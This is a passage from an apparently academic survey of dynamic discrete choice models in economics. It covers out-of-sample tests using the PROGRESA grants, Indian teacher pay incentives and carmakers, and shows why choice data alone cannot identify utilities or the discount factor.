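| Category | Within sample | One year ahead, 2008–2011 | From 2007, for 2009–2011 |
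|---|---|---|---|
| Compact cars | 2.6 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 1.9 to 2.0 |
| Midsize cars | 2.8 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Full-size pickups | 3.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 | 0.6 to 0.9 |

The autoregression fit better within the sample in every category, partly because the quality ladder model can predict only whole levels. After 2007, the autoregression still did better in compact cars but no longer did in midsize cars. In pickups, it predicted quality better one year ahead but worse over several years. For market shares, the quality ladder model's errors over several years were 0.5 to 0.6 times as large as the autoregression's in pickups and about 0.8 times as large in midsize cars.

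Xu and colleagues suggest that the structural model does better over several years where the change in conditions has a larger effect. This is plausible because the autoregression forecasts quality without using fuel prices, while firms in the quality ladder model adjust their investments to those prices. But the explanation rests on three categories, and their follow-up analysis supports it only in part. They estimated the effect of fuel prices on sales at −0.65 for pickups, −0.10 for midsize cars and −0.07 for compact cars, with standard errors of 0.03. Sales of midsize and compact cars seem almost equally sensitive to fuel prices, yet the forecasting results for the two categories are opposite.

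The weakness of the autoregression may better explain the midsize result. The autoregression for midsize cars has 16 coefficients estimated from 24 years of data, and none is statistically significant. It may have fitted chance patterns in the pre-2007 data that did not continue. The quality ladder model has only two parameters governing how quality changes, ρ and δ, so it had less room to overfit.

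The holdout years also included a deep recession and the bankruptcies of General Motors and Chrysler, which together owned three of the four pickup brands. As in Texas, the holdout sample differed in more than the policy or price of interest.

In the 2005 results of its holdout test, Keane and Wolpin's model clearly beat only one of the four benchmarks, the logit with five state averages. Xu and colleagues, however, say it beat several.

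The carmaker study gives little information about how patient firms are. Xu and colleagues fixed the annual discount factor β at .925, and their main conclusions stayed the same when they changed it to .9, .95 or .975.

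## Randomised experiments as held-out data: school grants, teachers' pay and rental cars

When Keane and Wolpin's model predicted poorly in Texas, the cause could have been a wrong response to benefits or something else about the state. A randomised experiment removes most of this ambiguity. Chance decides who faces the new policy, so the two groups should otherwise differ only by sampling error. Todd and Wolpin (2023) point out in *The Best of Both Worlds* that if a model estimated on one group badly mispredicts the other, the model is at fault.

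In 1985 David Wise estimated a model of housing demand on families without a rent subsidy, then used it to predict how families with a randomly assigned subsidy would respond. Todd and Wolpin know of no one who followed his example until they did, about twenty years later, with a Mexican school grant.

### Pricing a grant that nobody had received

Mexico's PROGRESA programme began in 1997 and paid poor families whose children attended school regularly. In late 1998, the monthly grant ranged from 70 pesos for a child in grade 3 to 255 pesos for a girl and 225 for a boy in grade 9. The grants and some other cash aid averaged $55 a month per family, about a quarter of family income. To evaluate the programme, officials randomly chose 320 villages to receive it from autumn 1998 and kept 186 as controls.

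In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) tried to predict the effect of the grants from data on landless families who had never received one, both in the control villages and in the treatment villages before the grants began. (The final version is Wolpin and Todd (2006), *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*.) School was free up to grade 9, so the price of attending had never varied.

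Their solution was to use children's wages. A family that sends a child to school gives up what the child could have earned, and that amount does vary. Todd and Wolpin explain the idea with a family that has one child and thinks only about the current year. The child can go to school or earn w pesos. School is worth α + ε pesos to the parents, where ε differs between families and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The parents choose school if α + ε is greater than w. With a grant of b pesos for attending, they choose it if α + ε + b is greater than w. The probabilities are

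P(school) = Φ((α − w) / σ)

P(school with grant) = Φ((α + b − w) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The grant has exactly the same effect as a wage cut of b pesos. Suppose α is 7,000, σ is 2,000 and the child could earn 6,000. The chance of school is then 69%, and a grant of 2,000 raises it to 93%. Without any grant, it would also be 93% for a child who could earn only 4,000. A researcher who compares families facing the two wages can therefore work out what the grant would do.

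This works only if something changes wages without also changing how much parents value school. The full model uses distance to the nearest city. Children in remote villages earn less, and Todd and Wolpin assume that remoteness doesn't affect how much parents value having a child at home. They also assume that a peso of grant has the same effect as a peso of a child's earnings. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago, who studied the same programme, allowed the two effects to differ. This required estimating their model on families that received the grant, so they could no longer use those families as a test.

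The wage data are also sparse. Only about 8% of children aged 12 to 15 worked for pay, and the model has to estimate what the rest could have earned. It puts the average wage offer at about a third of the average wage that working children received. Among working children, it overpredicts wages by about 10% for boys and 28% for girls.

In the full model, a married couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each child aged 6 to 15 goes to school, stays at home or, from age 12, works for pay. The couple can't save or borrow, and they plan ahead until the wife is 59. Families are of three unobserved types, which differ in how much they value schooling and children, among other things. The model's predictions for school, work and home passed a chi-square test at every age, but this means little because Todd and Wolpin chose the form of the utility function partly by how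 well it fitted.

### Predicted and actual attendance

The main test was predicting attendance in the treatment villages in 1998, after the grants began. The table gives the percentage of eligible children in school.

| Children | Girls, actual | Girls, model | Boys, actual | Boys, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 6–11 | 98.5 | 97.1 | 98.7 | 97.1 |
| Aged 12–13 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 89.4 | 87.6 |
| Aged 14–15 | 51.3 | 57.3 | 61.2 | 65.6 |
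| Aged 12–15, behind in school | 71.4 | 72.3 | 71.6 | 72.9 |
| Aged 13–15, behind, finished grade 6 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 66.7 |

(A footnote in the paper gives the two figures for girls aged 14 and 15 the other way round, but only this order agrees with the actual attendance rate for all girls aged 12 to 15.)

For all children aged 12 to 15, the model's predictions are within a percentage point of the actual rate for both sexes. The predictions are too optimistic for the oldest children and for those who had finished primary school late, the two groups most at risk of dropping out.

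Attendance rates are easy to predict, however, because most of these children would have gone to school anyway. The grant's effect is harder to predict. Todd and Wolpin measured it in three ways: comparing treatment and control villages in 1998, comparing treatment villages before and after the grants, and subtracting the change in control villages from the change in treatment villages. To calculate the effect the model predicted, they took three groups of children without grants and subtracted each group's actual attendance from its predicted attendance with grants. The next table gives the lowest and highest of the three measured effects and of the three predicted effects, in percentage points.

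| Children | Girls, experiment | Girls, model | Boys, experiment | Boys, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 12–15 | 7.9 to 11.5 | 6.4 to 10.1 | 3.1 to 6.8 | 7.7 to 10.8 |
| Aged 12–15, behind in school | 12.7 to 14.5 | 8.2 to 10.7 | 4.0 to 7.4 | 10.6 to 11.8 |
| Aged 13–15, behind, finished grade 6 | 7.1 to 21.2 | 16.2 to 25.9 | 1.2 to 7.6 | 13.7 to 19.0 |

(For boys in the last row, the paper prints experimental effects of 0.8 to 5.7, which don't match its own attendance rates. The figures here are calculated from those rates.)

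The model predicts the effect well for girls as a whole but somewhat underestimates it for girls who were behind in school. For boys, it predicts roughly twice the measured effect or more in every row. The abstract states that the predictions track the experiment closely, and the conclusion adds that they were better for girls.

The model greatly overstated the effect on boys but still predicted their attendance within a point because two errors cancelled out. Without grants, it predicts that 65.0% of boys aged 12 to 15 in the treatment villages would have attended in 1998, about 8 points below the 72.5% who attended in the control villages. It then adds 12.1 points for the grant, about 8 points more than the actual difference of 3.8 between the two sets of villages. The same thing happened with girls, with errors of 3 to 4 points.

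The experiment was not very precise either. The comparison for boys uses 262 boys in the treatment villages and 182 in the control villages. If their outcomes are independent, the standard error of the 3.8-point difference is about 4.2 points, so an effect of 12 points is barely compatible with the data. The full sample, which includes families with land, shows larger effects for boys, similar to those for girls. The gap between the prediction and the experimental result may therefore be partly due to chance in which boys were in the landless sample.

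Control families may also have guessed that the programme would reach them and kept their sons in school. Todd and Wolpin doubt this, because officials took care not to tell these families about the programme and because the model fits about equally well in 1997 and 1998. But attendance among control boys rose by 3.7 points between those years, while the model predicted no change. The rise could easily be chance, but if anticipation caused it, comparing treatment and control villages in 1998 would understate the grant's effect on boys.

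### Paying teachers by the day

The Mexican study estimated its model on the control group and tested it on the treatment group. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011) did the reverse in *Incentives Work*. They worked with Seva Mandir, an organisation that runs one-teacher village schools in Rajasthan, India, where teachers were absent 44% of the time. In September 2003, Seva Mandir gave cameras to the teachers in 57 randomly selected schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera recorded the time.

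These teachers earned 500 rupees a month, plus 50 rupees for every day they worked beyond the tenth. Teachers in 56 comparison schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month. Over the next two and a half years, teachers with cameras were absent 21% of the time, compared with 42% for the others.

Duflo and colleagues could not learn how teachers respond to money from teachers on flat pay, so they needed the treatment group for estimation. The value of a day's work to teachers in this group changed over the month. With five days left, a teacher who had worked only five days could reach ten at most, so he had nothing more to earn that month. One who had already worked ten days earned 50 rupees for each extra day. Both started again from zero on the first of the next month. Teachers who had missed out on the bonus were 19 percentage points more likely to work on the first day of the new month than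 on the last day of the old one. Teachers already earning the bonus showed no such jump.

In the model, a teacher decides each morning whether to work. A day off is worth μ + ε, where μ is its average value and ε is that day's shock. Let W(t, d) be the expected value of the rest of the month to a teacher who has worked d days before day t. Then

W(t, d) = E max{μ + ε + W(t + 1, d), W(t + 1, d + 1)}

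At the end of the month, W is λ times the month's pay, where λ is the value of a rupee. A researcher can solve the model backwards from the last day, as in the retirement models. If the shocks have a standard normal distribution and don't persist, the chance of working on day t is

P(work) = Φ(W(t + 1, d + 1) − W(t + 1, d) − μ)

Early in the month, a day's work earns nothing immediately but brings the teacher closer to the bonus. The study fixes the discount factor within the month at 1, so it doesn't estimate how patient teachers are.

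### Eight accounts of the same teachers

Some teachers are more diligent than others, and a teacher who is ill today will probably be ill tomorrow. Duflo and colleagues tried eight versions of the model with different assumptions about diligence and how long absences persist. They set the bonus to zero and compared the predicted attendance with actual attendance in the comparison schools. They got a second test when Seva Mandir changed the pay rule in December 2006, after they had first estimated the model. Under the new rule, teachers earned 700 rupees for up to 12 days attended and 70 rupees for each day beyond that.

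The table gives the average number of days worked per month.

| Version | Differences between teachers in μ | Persistence from day to day | With bonus | Without bonus | New pay rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | | | 17.2 | 12.9 | 17.4 |
| I | None | None | 17.2 | 1.3 | 21.5 |
| II | A separate value for each teacher | None | 17.3 | 7.0 | 20.0 |
| III | None | Shocks carry over | 16.9 | 1.4 | 21.5 |
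| IV | One bell curve | Shocks carry over | 16.3 | 1.2 | 21.6 |
| V | Two bell curves | Shocks carry over | 16.8 | 12.9 | 17.8 |
| VI | One bell curve | Yesterday's absence matters | 18.4 | 9.8 | 20.2 |
| VII | As VI, using only the days around the change of month | Yesterday's absence matters | 17.6 | 11.3 | 19.3 |
| VIII | As VI, plus test scores and local attendance | Yesterday's absence matters | 18.2 | 10.6 | 19.9 |

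All eight versions come within about a day of actual attendance under the bonus. Without the bonus, their predictions range from one to thirteen days a month.

The simplest assumptions, used in Version I, give misleading estimates of μ (1.564) and λ (0.049). These imply that teachers hate going to work but respond strongly to money. Without a bonus, the chance of working on any day is Φ(−1.564), or about 6%, which is 1.3 days a month. A guaranteed bonus of 50 rupees raises the chance to Φ(2.45 − 1.564), or 81%.

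Teachers who are often absent early in the month tend to lose the chance of a bonus and carry on being absent, while those who attend regularly earn the bonus and carry on attending. A model that treats all teachers as alike has to attribute the whole difference to the 50 rupees. Version V puts most teachers in a group that prefers to work on a typical day, with or without a bonus, and about 2% in a group that strongly prefers to stay away. The estimated value of a rupee falls to 0.013, less than a quarter of its value in version IV, which has only one group.

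This result is much more decisive than that of the Texas test. Attendance at the comparison schools rules out versions I to IV, though a researcher who looked only at average attendance under the bonus would have had little reason to doubt them.

The exact match of version V is less impressive than it looks, because Duflo and colleagues had the comparison group's attendance while developing the models, and they prefer the versions that came closer to it. Picking the best of eight forecasts after seeing the actual attendance makes a close match more likely. Versions VI to VIII, which they also prefer, imply that the bonus added 6 to 9 days a month, while the actual difference was about 4.

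The comparison also tests both the model and the assumption that the cameras affected attendance only through pay. Teachers with cameras were paid differently and also knew that Seva Mandir was recording their attendance every day. If the recording alone made them work more, a correct model with the bonus set to zero would predict higher attendance than in the comparison schools. Duflo and colleagues take the match as evidence that the cameras had no effect of their own. But if the cameras did have an effect, a model that underestimated attendance without the bonus could produce the same match.

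The new pay rule provided a fresher test. Attendance rose only slightly, from 17.16 to 17.39 days. Version V predicted 17.77, which was 0.4 days too high, and versions VI to VIII were 1.9 to 2.8 days too high. Duflo and colleagues say that all four perform well. A forecast of no change would have been off by 0.2 days, so the test gives no evidence that even version V improves on that forecast. The test is strong evidence against versions I, III and IV, which predicted about four extra days.

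### A company that sold its cars too soon

The models of parents and teachers, like Rust's model of Zurcher, assume that people already do what is best by their own preferences. Cho and Rust (2008) studied a car rental company that seemed not to, because it replaced its cars after about three years, or 45,000 miles. Their simulations implied that keeping the cars for about five years, or 90,000 miles, would raise discounted profits by between 6% and more than 140%, depending on the type of vehicle. The company was convinced enough to run an experiment, and Cho and Rust (2010), in *The Flat Rental Puzzle*, reported early results in line with the prediction. A researcher who assumed that the company was maximising its profits would probably have inferred from the early sales that old cars were very expensive to keep. The estimated costs would have fitted the company's behaviour but been wrong.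 However, old cars may really have a hidden cost, such as a reputation for breakdowns, which could take years to show up in an experiment.

### Whether to hold out data at all

Holding out half of an experiment leaves less data for estimation, and from a Bayesian point of view there is no reason to do it. A Bayesian starts with a probability for each model and multiplies it by the model's marginal likelihood, which is the probability the model gave to the data, averaged over all the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand. This averaging already penalises a model flexible enough to fit anything. The best forecast is the average of the models' forecasts, weighted by the updated probabilities. Under squared-error loss, the expected loss of any other forecast is higher by the square of its distance from this average.

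Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013), in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, accept this argument but point out that it fails when researchers revise their models after seeing the data. The marginal likelihood of the final version then overstates how well the data support the theory, and a penalty for extra parameters doesn't correct this because it doesn't account for the versions the researchers tried and dropped.

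To show when a holdout helps, they imagine a government that has tested one level of school subsidy and wants to know the effect of a higher one. It hires two modellers. Each believes that attendance y follows

y = θ(x + s) + u

where s is the subsidy, u is noise and x is some characteristic of the household, such as the child's potential wage with its sign reversed. The modellers disagree about which characteristic x is. In both models, x and s have the same effect θ, for the same reason that a grant acts like a wage cut in the Mexican study. This link allows each modeller to learn about subsidies from households that never received one.

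Suppose the government gives both modellers all the data and rewards them for the fit they report. Each can improve that fit by dropping the link between the effects of x and s, and by choosing prior beliefs centred on the values that fit best. Without that link, however, the estimated effect of the subsidy is little more than the difference in average attendance between the two groups, which the government could have calculated without hiring the modellers.

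Alternatively, the government can withhold some of the attendance data and ask each modeller for a probability distribution for the measured effect of the subsidy. It then pays each modeller according to the logarithm of the probability density he gave to the effect it finds. A modeller expects to earn most by reporting what he believes, so shifting his distribution to suit the data he has seen would lower his expected payment. The government uses the forecasts to choose between the models, then releases all the data so that the modellers can re-estimate θ. The only loss from withholding the data is some information about which model is better.

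Their numerical example has 1,000 households, half with a subsidy of 2 and half with none, and the government wants a forecast for a subsidy of 4. Each model starts out equally likely to be true. Even an honest Bayesian with all the data would favour the true model only 68% of the time. When the modellers see all the data and adjust their models, the average squared error of the forecast exceeds the Bayesian's by about 9.5 on the paper's scale. The excess is much smaller with a holdout, and smallest when the modellers receive half of the data, all from one arm of the experiment.

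Showing both modellers a single arm works best because they must then predict the effect of the subsidy from theory alone. If they see some of both groups, they can estimate the effect directly, and their forecasts become harder to tell apart. The same happens if they have too little data to predict much, or so much that they already know most of the answer.

The 9.5 comes almost entirely from poor estimates of θ. Adjusting the models hardly changes which of them appears to fit better. So the large gain from holdouts in this example depends on the assumption that modellers with all the data will abandon the link between x and s. Researchers who add a switching cost or an age effect, as Keane and Wolpin did in the career model, usually keep most of their theory, so the gain from a holdout could be much smaller.

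The scheme also requires that the modellers don't know the withheld results. Todd and Wolpin kept the 1998 treatment data out of their estimation, but the first draft of their paper is dated 2002, and several evaluations of PROGRESA had appeared by 2000. Anyone working on the programme by then could have known roughly how much the grants had raised attendance. Duflo and colleagues had the data from both arms of their experiment from the start. Neither team worked under anything like the payment scheme, which would have discouraged them from adjusting a model until its forecast looked right.

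### How far one good forecast goes

A correct forecast favours a model only to the extent that rival models would have got it wrong. In the Mexican experiment, attendance among girls aged 12 to 15 was 7.9 percentage points higher in the treatment villages, with a standard error of about 4.6 if each girl is treated as an independent observation. That result is only 1.2 times as likely under a model that predicts a 5-point effect as under one that predicts 12 points, although the difference would matter a great deal to a government budgeting for the programme. The teachers' experiment was more informative because the rival versions' predictions differed by more than eleven days a month.

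Even a precise result tests only the parts of a model that the forecast depends on. The Mexican grant arrives in the same year that the child attends school, so parents need no foresight to respond to it, and even the one-year version of the model, in which parents ignore the future, can predict a response. A good forecast of the grant's effect is therefore evidence about how families trade schooling against income, but very little evidence about their discount factor. Learning about the discount factor requires an experiment that changes future payoffs while keeping current ones the same.

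Todd and Wolpin then used the model to compare policies that Mexico had not tried. One was to stop paying for grades below 6 and spend the same money on larger grants for the higher grades. The model predicts that this would increase the gain in average schooling by 20 to 25%, from 0.54 years to between 0.65 and 0.68. The experiment offers some support for this forecast because it tested the same kind of payment at a different size.

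Another option was to pay families 30,000 pesos when a child finished grade 9, and nothing before then. The model predicts that this would raise the share of girls finishing grade 9 from about 19% to 29%. This prediction depends on how much parents value a payment that may be years away, which the experiment did not test. Both forecasts assume that children's wages would stay the same even if many more children left work for school. If those wages rose by 25%, the model predicts that the original grant would increase schooling by only 85% as much for girls and 69% as much for boys.

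Duflo and colleagues used version V in the same way, to look for a cheaper pay rule. They calculated that Seva Mandir could get the same 17 days of attendance a month for 22% less by raising the bonus to 75 rupees a day but paying it only after the 21st day. Most teachers would then work for weeks before earning any bonus, and many would never earn one. In 2006 Seva Mandir raised the threshold only from 10 days to 12, so attendance after that change gives little indication of what teachers would do if the threshold were 21.

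## Why a perfect fit can hide the wrong utilities

The eight versions of the teachers' model fitted about equally well under the bonus but predicted widely different attendance without it. A larger sample might have ruled some of them out, because each version restricted how teachers could differ. Without some restrictions, no amount of data on choices would help, because for any choice probabilities and any discount factor β, some utility function reproduces those probabilities exactly.

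Economists call two models observationally equivalent if they imply the same choice probabilities in every observed state. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the model's assumptions, would determine it. Rust stated in 1994 that choices alone identify neither utilities nor the discount factor β, and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out how much the data leave undetermined.

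With two actions, the data provide one free choice probability per state, but the model has two utilities per state. Rust's 90 mileage bins give 90 replacement probabilities, which the researcher has to explain with 180 utilities and the discount factor β, so the model has more unknowns than the data can determine. The usual remedy is a normalisation, which fixes the utility of one action in every state, most often at zero, but leaves β free. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) points out that researchers rarely have data on the fixed utility, and that the value they choose can change their other estimates and their forecasts.

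### The proof

Suppose the researcher knows the choice probabilities P(a | x), all strictly between 0 and 1, and the transition probabilities f(x′ | a, x). She picks any β with 0 ≤ β < 1, a reference action r, and any utilities u(r, x) for that action. The rest follows in three steps, which *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) sets out for the case where the reference utility is zero.

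The choice probabilities give the differences in value between actions, as in Hotz and Miller's estimation method:

v(a, x) − v(r, x) = log[P(a | x) / P(r | x)]

The normalisation then gives the levels. The logit formula implies that V(x) = v(r, x) − log P(r | x), so the value of the reference action satisfies

v(r, x) = u(r, x) + β Σₓ′ f(x′ | r, x) [v(r, x′) − log P(r | x′)]

This is one linear equation per state, and the only unknowns are the values v(r, x). Because β is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution. Adding the differences from the first step to these values gives the values of all the other actions.

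Finally, rearranging the Bellman equation gives the utilities:

u(a, x) = v(a, x) − β Σₓ′ f(x′ | a, x) V(x′)

A person with these utilities and this β would choose with exactly the probabilities P(a | x) that the researcher started with. The values v and V satisfy her Bellman equation by construction, and that equation has only one solution, so they are her values. The logit formula then turns them back into P(a | x). For each β and each normalisation, only one set of utilities gives this exact fit.

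None of these steps depends on where the probabilities came from. If people chose by rolling dice, with different dice for each state, the researcher could still find a patient planner and a myopic one who behave exactly the same way. Using another known continuous distribution instead of the extreme-value distribution would only change the formulas that link probabilities to values.

Magnac and Thesmar also found that a known final period doesn't solve the problem, because the researcher still needs the reference action's utility in every earlier period. Unobserved types make the problem worse. In a model with two periods and two types, they showed that the researcher can choose one type's probabilities almost arbitrarily, then adjust the other type's so that the average still matches the data.

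### A machine that wears out

A small example shows how far apart the utilities can be. A machine is either new or worn, and each period its owner keeps it or replaces it. If he keeps it, a new machine becomes worn with probability 0.3, and a worn one stays worn. Replacement costs nothing and yields a new machine next period. The owner replaces new machines 2% of the time and worn ones 20% of the time, and the researcher wants to know how much the owner values keeping a machine for one more period.

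If β is 0, the utility of keeping is the log-odds of keeping, which is log(0.98/0.02) = 3.89 for a new machine and log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 for a worn one.

Now suppose β is 0.9. Replacement leads to the same future from either state, so v(replace) is the same for new and worn machines. Since V(x) = v(replace) − log P(replace | x), having a new machine instead of a worn one is worth log(0.20/0.02) = 2.30. An owner who keeps a worn machine gives up that advantage next period, a loss of 0.9 × 2.30 = 2.07 today. He still keeps it 80% of the time, so keeping it must be worth 1.39 + 2.07 = 3.46 now. With a new machine he has only a 30% chance of the same loss, so keeping it is worth 3.89 + 0.3 × 2.07 = 4.51 now.

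The myopic owner gets 2.50 less utility per period from a worn machine than from a new one, while the patient owner gets only 1.05 less. (The bus-engine estimates differed in the same direction, with much steeper running costs for the myopic manager.) But both owners replace exactly 2% of new machines and 20% of worn ones, so the two models have the same likelihood in every sample, however large, including a random holdout sample. Charles Manski pointed out in 1993 that such a pair always exists, because every forward-looking model is observationally equivalent to a myopic one.

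The models make different predictions when the environment changes. Suppose new machines start to wear out with probability 0.6. The myopic owner ignores this and still replaces 20% of worn machines. For the patient owner, a new machine's advantage over a worn one falls from 2.30 to 1.51, so he replaces only about 11% of worn machines.

### Utilities made out of the probabilities

Knowing β isn't enough to recover the true utilities, as an extreme case shows. We can set the utility of every action to the log of its choice probability, u(a, x) = log P(a | x), and guess that V is zero in every state. Then v(a, x) = log P(a | x), and V(x) = log Σₐ P(a | x) = log 1 = 0, which confirms the guess. The logit formula gives back the probabilities P(a | x), so this utility function fits perfectly for any β. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning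 and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use it as a "pseudo-reward", a stand-in for the true utility.

These utilities don't explain the owner's motives, because they account for how seldom he replaces new machines only by assigning him a strong dislike of replacing them. They also make the future irrelevant to his choices. All states have the same value, so a change in how fast machines wear out has no effect on what he does, even if β is 0.9. Even a researcher who knew that β was 0.9 couldn't tell whether replacement of worn machines would fall to 11% or stay at 20% after such a change.

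Between these cases lies a whole family of utilities:

uₕ(a, x) = u(a, x) + β Σₓ′ f(x′ | a, x) h(x′) − h(x)

Here h can be any function of the state. In each period, the extra term subtracts h for the owner's current state and adds β times the expected h of his next state. The amount added in one period cancels the discounted amount subtracted in the next, so over an infinite horizon only −h for the starting state remains. The value of every plan changes by the same amount, so the owner's choices don't change. Setting h equal to V gives the log-probability utility, because u + βE[V] − V is v − V, which equals log P.

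Machine-learning researchers call this potential-based reward shaping, a term that Rawat and Rust trace to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and colleagues. Van der Laan and his co-authors add the converse, that for a given β and given transition probabilities, every utility function that produces the same choices belongs to this family. Choosing a normalisation therefore means choosing h.

The table gives four sets of utilities that fit the machine data perfectly. In the third row, the owner can resell a new machine for 2 units when he replaces it, but gets nothing for a worn one. The last three columns give the percentage of worn machines he replaces under the original wear rate, under the higher wear rate, and under the original wear rate if someone pays him 1 unit per replacement.

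| Model | β | Keep new | Keep worn | Replace new | Replace worn | Wear 0.3 | Wear 0.6 | Wear 0.3, with payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, free replacement | 0 | 3.89 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Patient, free replacement | 0.9 | 4.51 | 3.46 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 11 | 33 |
| Patient, new machines resell for 2 | 0.9 | 7.05 | 5.26 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 6 | 33 |
| Patient, log-probability utility | 0.9 | −0.02 | −0.22 | −3.91 | −1.61 | 20 | 20 | 33 |

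In a one-off choice, the data would at least identify how much better one action is than another, but in a dynamic model they don't. For example, the current utility of keeping a worn machine exceeds that of replacing it by 3.46, 5.26 and 1.39 units in the three patient models.

### What a fit test can reject

If utility can take any value in each state, the model can fit any set of choice probabilities. Abbring and Daljord write that the unrestricted model "has no empirical content". A perfect fit from such a model is no evidence that people plan ahead or maximise anything.

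Applied models can fail a fit test because they restrict utility. If running costs are linear, two parameters determine all 90 replacement probabilities, and few patterns of replacement satisfy that restriction. But a rejection is then evidence against the combination of the functional form, β and the assumed distribution of the shocks. A researcher who wants to keep β = 0 can therefore change the cost function until the model fits, as with the myopic bus manager's cubic costs.

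Each parameter that makes the utility function more flexible improves the fit, but also makes it easier for a model with the wrong discount factor β to fit equally well. Within-sample fit therefore tends to look best when the choices provide the least information about patience. A good fit from a less flexible model is more informative, provided there is some outside reason to believe its functional form.

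Some tests examine other assumptions. Rust's check on whether last month's decision predicts this month's can reject the theorem's assumption that shocks are independent over time. But it doesn't help determine β, because the researcher could add last month's decision to the state, and the three steps would again produce a perfectly fitting utility function for every β.

### Which forecasts survive

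A researcher may not need the true utilities. If every utility function that fits the data gives the same forecast, the forecast is identified even though the utilities are not. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) derived conditions for a forecast to be identified, covering nearly every kind of counterfactual economists compute. They treat β and the distribution of the shocks as known. Their conditions involve the transition probabilities and the proposed change, so a researcher can often check them before estimating any utilities.

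For the family of utilities above, a forecast is safe if the extra term, βE[h(x′)] − h(x), still cancels over time under the new conditions.

It does cancel when a policy adds a known amount to the utility of some action. In the table, a payment of 1 unit per replacement raises the replacement rate for worn machines to 33% in all three patient models, despite their very different utilities. The myopic model predicts 40%, so the researcher still needs the right β to make the forecast. The researcher also needs to know the payment in units of utility, which is hard if nothing in the data links utility to money.

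Kalouptsidi and colleagues put the career study's tuition subsidy and the teachers' bonus rules in this class. The versions of the teachers' model could still give different predictions for the bonus because each included its own estimate of what a rupee was worth to a teacher. When a model has unobserved types, the result also holds only if the researcher can first work out each type's choice probabilities, and those differed between the versions too.

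Forecasts also remain correct when a policy removes an action but doesn't change the states or transitions, because the extra term still cancels across the remaining actions. Economists have used such counterfactuals to study what would happen if patients couldn't switch medicines, or if politicians who leave Congress couldn't take private-sector jobs. Adding an action is riskier. The forecast is identified if the new action's utility is a weighted average of the existing actions' utilities, but this will rarely be true of a really new action.

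Forecasts of what happens when the transition probabilities change generally depend on which of the equally well-fitting utilities the model uses. The extra term cancels under the old transitions but not under the new ones, so the table's forecasts for faster wear range from 6% to 20% among models with the same β. Economists have made such forecasts for more volatile demand in the concrete industry and for a breakthrough in HIV treatment. Predicting how one group would behave with another's utilities, for instance minority women with white women's preferences, has the same weakness except in special cases, such as when both groups face the same transition probabilities.

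Wrong utilities can also give wrong predictions about percentage changes, though this is less obvious. The predictions are safe if the change scales the utility of every action in every state equally, but most policies of interest affect only one action. If a tax takes 10% off the utility of keeping a machine, the patient model with free replacement predicts that replacement of worn machines will rise from 20% to 21%. With the log-probability utility, the utility of keeping is negative, so taking 10% off makes keeping more attractive, and the model predicts that replacement will fall to 19%.

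### How much the normalisation matters in practice

Kalouptsidi and colleagues found larger distortions in a simulated market where firms pay to enter, bear a fixed cost while they operate, and receive a scrap value when they leave. Researchers can't identify all three amounts from firms' choices, so they usually set one to zero. If they set the fixed cost to zero, operating looks more profitable than it is, and the estimated entry cost and scrap value must be inflated to explain why more firms don't enter and stay. A subsidy that covers a percentage of the entry cost is then too generous in the model, and firms enter and leave repeatedly to take advantage of it. If they set the scrap value to zero instead, the estimated entry cost can even be negative, and the predicted effect of the subsidy may have the wrong sign.

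Kalouptsidi's team also had real data on American farmland, whose owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier study had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero because no better estimates were available. The team added the resale prices of fields, which they treated as a measure of the value V that choices alone can't reveal. This let them test the assumption of zero costs, and they rejected it. The assumption didn't affect the predicted long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But the old and new models predicted different responses to a higher cost of replanting crops, similar to a tax on fertiliser, and some of those responses went in opposite directions.

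Rust's demand curve for bus engines depends on a restriction of this kind. He assumed that replacing an engine costs the same whatever the old engine's mileage. If the cost could vary with mileage, perhaps because a less worn engine has a higher scrap value, the effect of a percentage increase in replacement costs would no longer be identified, even with β known.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues concluded that most published counterfactuals with new transition probabilities are identified given the studies' parametric assumptions. These forecasts therefore depend on those assumptions being right, which a good fit can't establish.

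*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) criticises the common practice of imposing a normalisation, describing it as harmless, and then presenting a forecast as identified when a different normalisation would have changed it. The paper proves that a forecast that varies with the normalisation can't be identified in general. A simple precaution is to recompute the forecast under a different normalisation that fits the choices equally well. If the forecast changes, the researcher needs evidence for the normalisation itself, such as a scrap price.

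Welfare is harder to forecast than behaviour. If all four utilities in the machine example double, every patient model in the table predicts the same new replacement rates. But the owner is better off in the model with free replacement, where no utility is negative, and worse off in the model with log-probability utilities, where all four are negative. Some welfare comparisons are still possible. Van der Laan and colleagues show that choices identify how much better one decision rule is than another for the same person, provided β and the transition probabilities don't change. The extra term shifts the value of both rules by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the difference between them.

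Even the safest category can fail when several decision-makers respond to one another. A subsidy of known size to one carmaker changes its rivals' behaviour, which changes the transition probabilities the carmaker faces. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that, for this reason, choices may not identify the forecast when a known amount is added to firms' payoffs, although they would in a model of a single firm.

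## What kinds of data reveal the discount factor

Yu Hao, Hiroyuki Kasahara and Katsumi Shimotsu report in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* that most studies fix the discount factor β between 0.9 and 0.99, while studies that estimate it often find lower values. They also cite evidence that allowing for more impatience can substantially change policy conclusions.

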